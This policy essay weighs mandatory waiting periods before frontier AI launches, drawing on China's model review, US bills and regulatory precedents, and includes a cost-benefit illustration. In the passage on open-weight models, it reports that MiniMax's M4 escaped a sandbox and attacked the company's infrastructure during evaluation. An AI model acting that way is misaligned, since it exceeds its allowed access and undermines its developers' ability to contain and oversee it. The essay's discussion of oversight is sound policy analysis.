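*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the existing requirements could be extended to cover severe risks. That seems feasible, since the CAC already has access to models before launch and can refuse approval. China also has people who can do some of the technical work. The paper cites a government-affiliated institute that examined 15 code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 and rated two as high risk. The CAC would still need specialists in weapons and hacking, and it would have to spend far longer on each frontier model than it can on each of the dozens of ordinary services it reviews a month.

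### Competitive models under compulsory review

Chinese developers have continued to launch models close to the American frontier under these rules, so compulsory review before launch is compatible with a productive AI industry, at least when the review concentrates on content and officials want the industry to grow. Local governments reward companies for registering, and Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) per algorithm. But the success of the large developers does not show that review burdens companies only lightly. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch abroad first, or sell to businesses instead of the public, and nobody has counted the products that companies abandoned.

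It is even harder to judge whether the reviews have made launches safer. The CAC does not publish its test results or the flaws that companies fixed to get approval, so the public reporting lag for those findings is indefinite. Its public lists give little more than each algorithm's name, purpose and number, and developers seldom publish the missing information themselves. SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reported in October 2026 that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. That figure deserves caution because it comes from a news summary, but it does not conflict with the filing numbers, since a company can complete a confidential assessment and publish nothing.

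Officials can also withhold approval for reasons unrelated to safety. Bit Wise pointed out that a licensing system gives the government a strong tool for social control today and could later give it one against frontier risks. A country that copied the procedure for reasons other than social control would need to limit what officials could refuse and let developers challenge refusals.

The gap is largest for open-weight models, because a developer can publish weights for the rest of the world without a filing for each foreign service that runs them. Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has since made a similar choice with its M4 model, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. During MiniMax's own evaluation and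 training, M4 found unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped from a sandbox and attacked the company's infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a small group of Chinese research institutions. The filing standard would not have required MiniMax to look for these dangers.

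## Proposals for a mandatory waiting period, and the arguments for and against

A mandatory waiting period sets a minimum time between the day a developer gives a model to outside testers or a regulator and the day it launches. This is a more limited power than that of China's internet regulator, which can hold back a chatbot until satisfied with its answers, however long that takes.

### Three ways to write the rule

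If the law requires only a fixed wait of, say, 30 days, the developer can launch on day 30 regardless of what testers find. Testers can publish a warning, and the developer may reconsider, but nobody can forbid the launch. Legislators could instead let the launch go ahead on day 30 unless the regulator objects, or ban it until the regulator approves, even if that takes a year.

The choice between a fixed wait, a power to object, and required approval matters most when the regulator is slow. An overworked regulator would let dangerous models through if it had to object by a deadline, and would delay harmless ones if it had to approve each launch. A fixed wait barely depends on the regulator, so officials would find it hard to abuse, but a determined company could wait until it ended and launch anyway.

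American merger law is the closest precedent for a fixed waiting period. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents, but they generally have to persuade a court to stop the deal. Even after a merger, a court can order the company to sell what it bought, at some cost. The comparison fails because no court can recall model weights that people have downloaded.

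Drug trials follow the objection rule. A company that wants to test a new drug in people for the first time sends its plans and laboratory data to the Food and Drug Administration, and may start 30 days later unless the agency puts the trial on hold. But the trial involves a small number of volunteers under medical supervision, so its AI equivalent is a limited release. The company needs full approval, usually after years of trials, before it can sell the drug to the public, while a frontier model can reach millions of people on its first day.

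Manufacturers of new chemicals must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before they start production. Until 2016, they could generally go ahead if the agency had not acted within that time. Congress then required the agency to decide on a chemical's risks before production could start, so the 90 days became a deadline within an approval system, and the agency often misses it. The comparison with AI fails because a developer can retrain a model a week after launch, whereas a chemical stays the same after review.

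A wait of 30 or 90 days would also be less generous for AI than these precedents make it look. Drug companies and merging companies submit much of the evidence, and officials spend the wait reviewing it, but outside testers of a frontier model would have to use that time to produce the evidence.

### What the bills and plans would do

The White House's May 2026 draft order set a voluntary review period of 90 days, and the signed order set one of up to 30 days. Two of the main proposals for mandatory oversight do not specify a number of days.

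US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to join and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

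The bill sets no minimum length for the tests and no score that a model must reach, so it does not amount to a ban on launch until approval. A developer that answered every request could launch on the day it joined the programme, even after a damning test report. Officials could delay a launch indirectly by asking for more material, since a developer that has not answered is not complying. The programme is mainly a way to collect evidence for later rules. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements.

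The U.S. Senate bill defines deployment as giving anyone access outside the developer's custody, and explicitly includes open-source releases. This covers open-weight models better than a rule about sales would. But it might also cover sending a checkpoint to a private tester such as METR, a step California's law excludes. If it does, a developer would need to join the government's programme before it could use private testers.

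*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, proposes oversight modeled on that of nuclear plants and large banks. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would have six months to write and publish a scale of AI hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to models and facilities, and would review safeguards during development. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need independent testing before deployment. The paper does not specify whether an examiner who found weak safeguards in a commercial model could stop its launch.

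Other plans in Congress also rely more on inspection than on a wait. The FRONTIER Act would license independent verifiers and require the largest developers to retain one for ongoing assessment (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though the bill includes an emergency authority. In September 2026 Senate negotiators considered a stronger draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The following month Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), which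 would make a waiting period irrelevant for such systems.

Several supporters of mandatory testing want the government to be able to refuse a launch. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way argues for vetting that determines whether a model is safe to release (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's proposed bill would limit this power to cases where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. By contrast, the Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June plan could not block a launch. In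 December, Microsoft joined the call for compulsory government tests before release, for models at what its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls "the true frontier".

OpenAI has since proposed a rule based on capability instead of time. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would rise over time, and the suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

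Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text. These are objections to the measure. A limit that depends on safeguards still has an advantage over a fixed waiting period, because the wait would end when the safeguards were ready. But someone would have to judge when they were adequate, and OpenAI's proposal relies on the companies agreeing.

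### The case for waiting

Outside testers often run out of time, as METR did with o1-preview and Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. In a September 2026 letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and FAR.AI told the Senate that models need "more examination" before deployment. FAR.AI tests models itself, so it might gain work from a rule requiring this, but it also knows how long testing takes.

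A compulsory wait would also protect careful companies from their competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". A company that holds a model back for a month may lose customers to one that doesn't, but that risk is smaller if everyone has to wait. The argument resembles those for speed limits and closing hours, and it does not assume bad intentions.

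Anthropic has shown that a company can delay a launch on its own. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the company delayed its latest model by six weeks because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Amodei called such delays costly, said this one could last longer, and hoped other companies would follow. Few developers are in as strong a position as Anthropic, which was leading the race when Dave Karpf questioned, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), whether the industry should police itself at all. A mandatory waiting period for all developers would not depend on the leader's goodwill or on whether a slower race suited the leader.

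Anthropic's six weeks were for building better safeguards, and a testing schedule can easily leave out time for that work. A useful rule would reserve part of the waiting period for fixing problems, or restart the period when testers find a serious one.

The case for a waiting period is strongest for releases that nobody can undo. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o within days, but Z.ai could not have withdrawn GLM-5.3. Closed models can also do permanent harm, though their developers can prevent further harm.

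### What a wait would cost

Every day of waiting keeps people from using a useful product. Amodei supports slowing down, but he also describes the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. A 30-day wait does little harm if a chatbot is only slightly better than last month's, because people can keep using the old one. The harm would be much greater for a model that could do something valuable for the first time.

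People who defend computer systems may lose the most from a waiting period. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that they are in a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives them an advantage over attackers. A wait could use up part of that period. But a rule that delays only the launch can still allow defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That does little for a small hospital or a volunteer programmer who isn't given early access.

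Foreign competition has been the most influential objection in Washington. Trump cited America's lead over China when he refused to sign the May draft. Amodei also rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Chinese developers are roughly seven to eight months behind, according to IAPS's *After Mythos*, so a 30-day wait would equal about an eighth of that lead.

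However, a wait before launch does not stop the developer from training the next model. If every launch moves back by 30 days, customers get each model 30 days later, but the delay does not grow with each model. The American lead in the laboratory would shrink only if companies depended heavily on early sales or customer feedback to build the next model. That is possible, but the effect is weaker than the objection suggests. A pause in training, unlike a wait before launch, would delay work on the next model. Amodei has said he is open to pausing training or deployment where safeguards are missing, and would let the government's testing centre decide when that is necessary.

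Foreign open-weight models limit what a mandatory waiting period can achieve. Delaying GPT-5.6 would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3, and some customers might switch to the foreign model during the wait. American law could require a wait from companies that sell access to foreign models in the United States, but it could not control every downloaded copy. A waiting period would still delay the most capable models, which are mostly closed.

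### Whether extra days would produce better findings

There are already too few testers, and a waiting period does not create more. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) says that OpenAI's June plan depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Microsoft replies that governments can build on standards and practices that companies and testers already use. A legal requirement would also give companies a reason to pay for testing, which would attract new firms. Some of these firms might compete by being lenient, so Anthropic proposes a rating and assignment system to match evaluators to developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It would be sensible to fund testers before a waiting period takes effect.

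Even with enough testers, some questions would remain unanswered after 60 days, such as whether a model is trustworthy or has learned to avoid detection. METR has argued that answering them takes deep access to a company's internal systems rather than more time. Supporters of a waiting period can reply that the law could require both, and Amodei's proposals for legislation do include evaluators who work inside the company. If legislators could require only one, better access would probably help more with research on deception, and more time with work that testers already know how to do, such as attacking safeguards and running long hacking tasks.

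A waiting period at launch would also miss harm that happens earlier, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The coalition's letter therefore also asked for examination before companies deploy models internally. Anthropic plans to experiment with a two-week delay before it uses a frontier model to train other models, which would apply the wait to internal use, where some of the danger now arises.

People may also trust a model too much because it has completed an official wait. Brundage (2026) points out that outsiders lack reliable ways to check the safety claims of leading developers, and a mandatory wait would not by itself provide them. A bank might reasonably assume that 30 days of testing had covered its own use of the model when the testers had looked only at biological weapons risks. The best response is to publish what the testers examined, what they could not examine and how long they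 had. That would reduce the misunderstanding, though many customers would still see only that the model had passed.

Finally, officials could use control over launches to reward friends or punish critics. The White House's unpublished framework has already raised this worry, and Stan called such secrecy an advantage for the large companies that have read the rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* supports a power to restrict or pause deployment, but only in the most serious cases and with "a fair and clearly defined procedure". Written reasons and appeals, which De Mooy proposed for the voluntary review, would make abuse harder. A fixed wait's main protection against political abuse is that it leaves officials almost nothing to decide, though this also makes it weaker as a safety measure.

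### An illustration: how long should the wait be?

The arguments can be put into a simple formula. Waiting *d* days is worthwhile if

*p* × *q(d)* × *H* > *B* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *q(d)* the chance that testers find it within *d* days, *H* the harm avoided if they do, and *B* the benefit lost for each day of delay. In an invented example, *p* is 0.02, *B* is 1 and *H* is 5,000, so the harm equals 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, of the model's benefits.

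| Wait | *q(d)* | Expected harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.4 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 days | 0.6 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 days | 0.7 | 70 | 60 | 10 |

Twenty days is the best of the three options. The last 40 days of the 60-day wait lose 40 units of value and prevent only 10 units of harm, because testers make most of their discoveries early. If the developer would have given testers 10 days voluntarily, a 20-day rule raises the net gain by only 10 units, and a 60-day rule lowers it by 20 compared with no rule.

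The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Assumption changed | Net gain, 10 days | Net gain, 20 days | Net gain, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Flaw half as likely (*p* = 0.01) | 10 | 10 | −25 |
| Delay twice as costly (*B* = 2) | 20 | 20 | −50 |
| Harm ten times as large (*H* = 50,000) | 390 | 580 | 640 |
| Flaw hard to find (*q* = 0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

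With the other numbers unchanged, a waiting period is not worthwhile if *H* is below 1,250. A 10-day wait is best from there to 2,500, a 20-day wait up to 20,000, and a 60-day wait above that. So people who agree on everything else can want very different rules if some expect AI to cause at most ordinary product failures and others fear a catastrophe.

*H* also depends on what would happen without the wait. If hackers would publish a jailbreak on the first day and the developer would block it by the end of the week, finding it beforehand avoids only a few days of harm. *H* is much larger for the same flaw in an open-weight model, because the exposure never ends. This makes it hard to justify the same waiting period for open-weight and closed models.

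The formula assumes that the developer fixes every flaw the testers find. If the developer fixed only half of those flaws before launch, the gains would fall to those in the table's row for a flaw half as likely. Nobody knows the real values of *p* and *q(d)*, so the calculation is more useful for seeing what people disagree about than for choosing between 20 days and 25.

### Four models in seven weeks

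Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The company had released one of the earlier models, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users on 28 October, so a rule that applied to launches might not have covered it yet.

A 30-day wait would not have reduced the number of models. If Google had handed over Neon on the day it was ready, the launch would have moved to 18 December. The difficulty is the testers' workload. With Google releasing a model about every two weeks, testers would have about two of its models to test at any time under a 30-day rule, and six or seven under a 90-day rule, in addition to other companies' models. A single team that spent the European code's 20 business days on each of the four models in turn would need 16 weeks to test seven weeks of releases.

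If testers had to divide their time so that 20 days achieved only what 10 had before, the net gain from a 20-day wait in the illustration would fall from 40 to 20, because testers would find less while the losses from delay stayed the same.

Earlier plans assumed a slower pace of launches. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that regulators might eventually authorise launches, and expected only a few companies to train frontier models, only once or twice a year. That estimate may still be roughly right for the largest training runs, since a company can make several products from one run. Regulators could therefore require a full wait for the first and strongest model in a family and a short check for the others.

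Companies would adapt to a mandatory waiting period. They might launch fewer models with more improvements in each, which would give testers more time with each model but make each launch a bigger and less predictable step. They might also call a new model an update to avoid the wait.

### Which updates should start a new wait

Existing rules mostly depend on whether a model has become more capable. Google's safety framework refers to "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as quoted in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. OpenAI's framework calls for a revised report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system but does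 not define the phrase.

A capability test would probably have missed the GPT-4o update, which made the model more flattering but not noticeably more capable. It would also have missed the danger of letting Grok edit strangers' photos and post the results on a social network. The table suggests how a rule could treat different changes, using cases where the right answer now seems fairly clear.

| Change | Treatment | Reason |
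|---|---|---|
| New model well above the developer's last one | Full wait | Earlier results say little about it |
| Variant that scores no higher on dangerous tasks | Check lasting a few days | Most earlier results still apply |
| Retraining that changes how the model treats users | Check lasting a few days, with old and new versions side by side | A short comparison could have caught GPT-4o's flattery |
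| New tool or much larger audience | Test of the finished product | Grok's images did most harm because X published them |
| Publishing the weights of a model already online | Full wait | Nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards |
| Repair of a known flaw | No wait; report it afterwards | Delay would lengthen the exposure period |

The exemption for repairs is essential, because making OpenAI wait 30 days to repair ChatGPT Agent would have left users exposed to the flaws CAISI had found. But a developer could call almost any upgrade a repair. Developers should therefore have to send the regulator test results from before and after the change within a few days, and withdraw the new version if it turns out to do more than fix the flaw.
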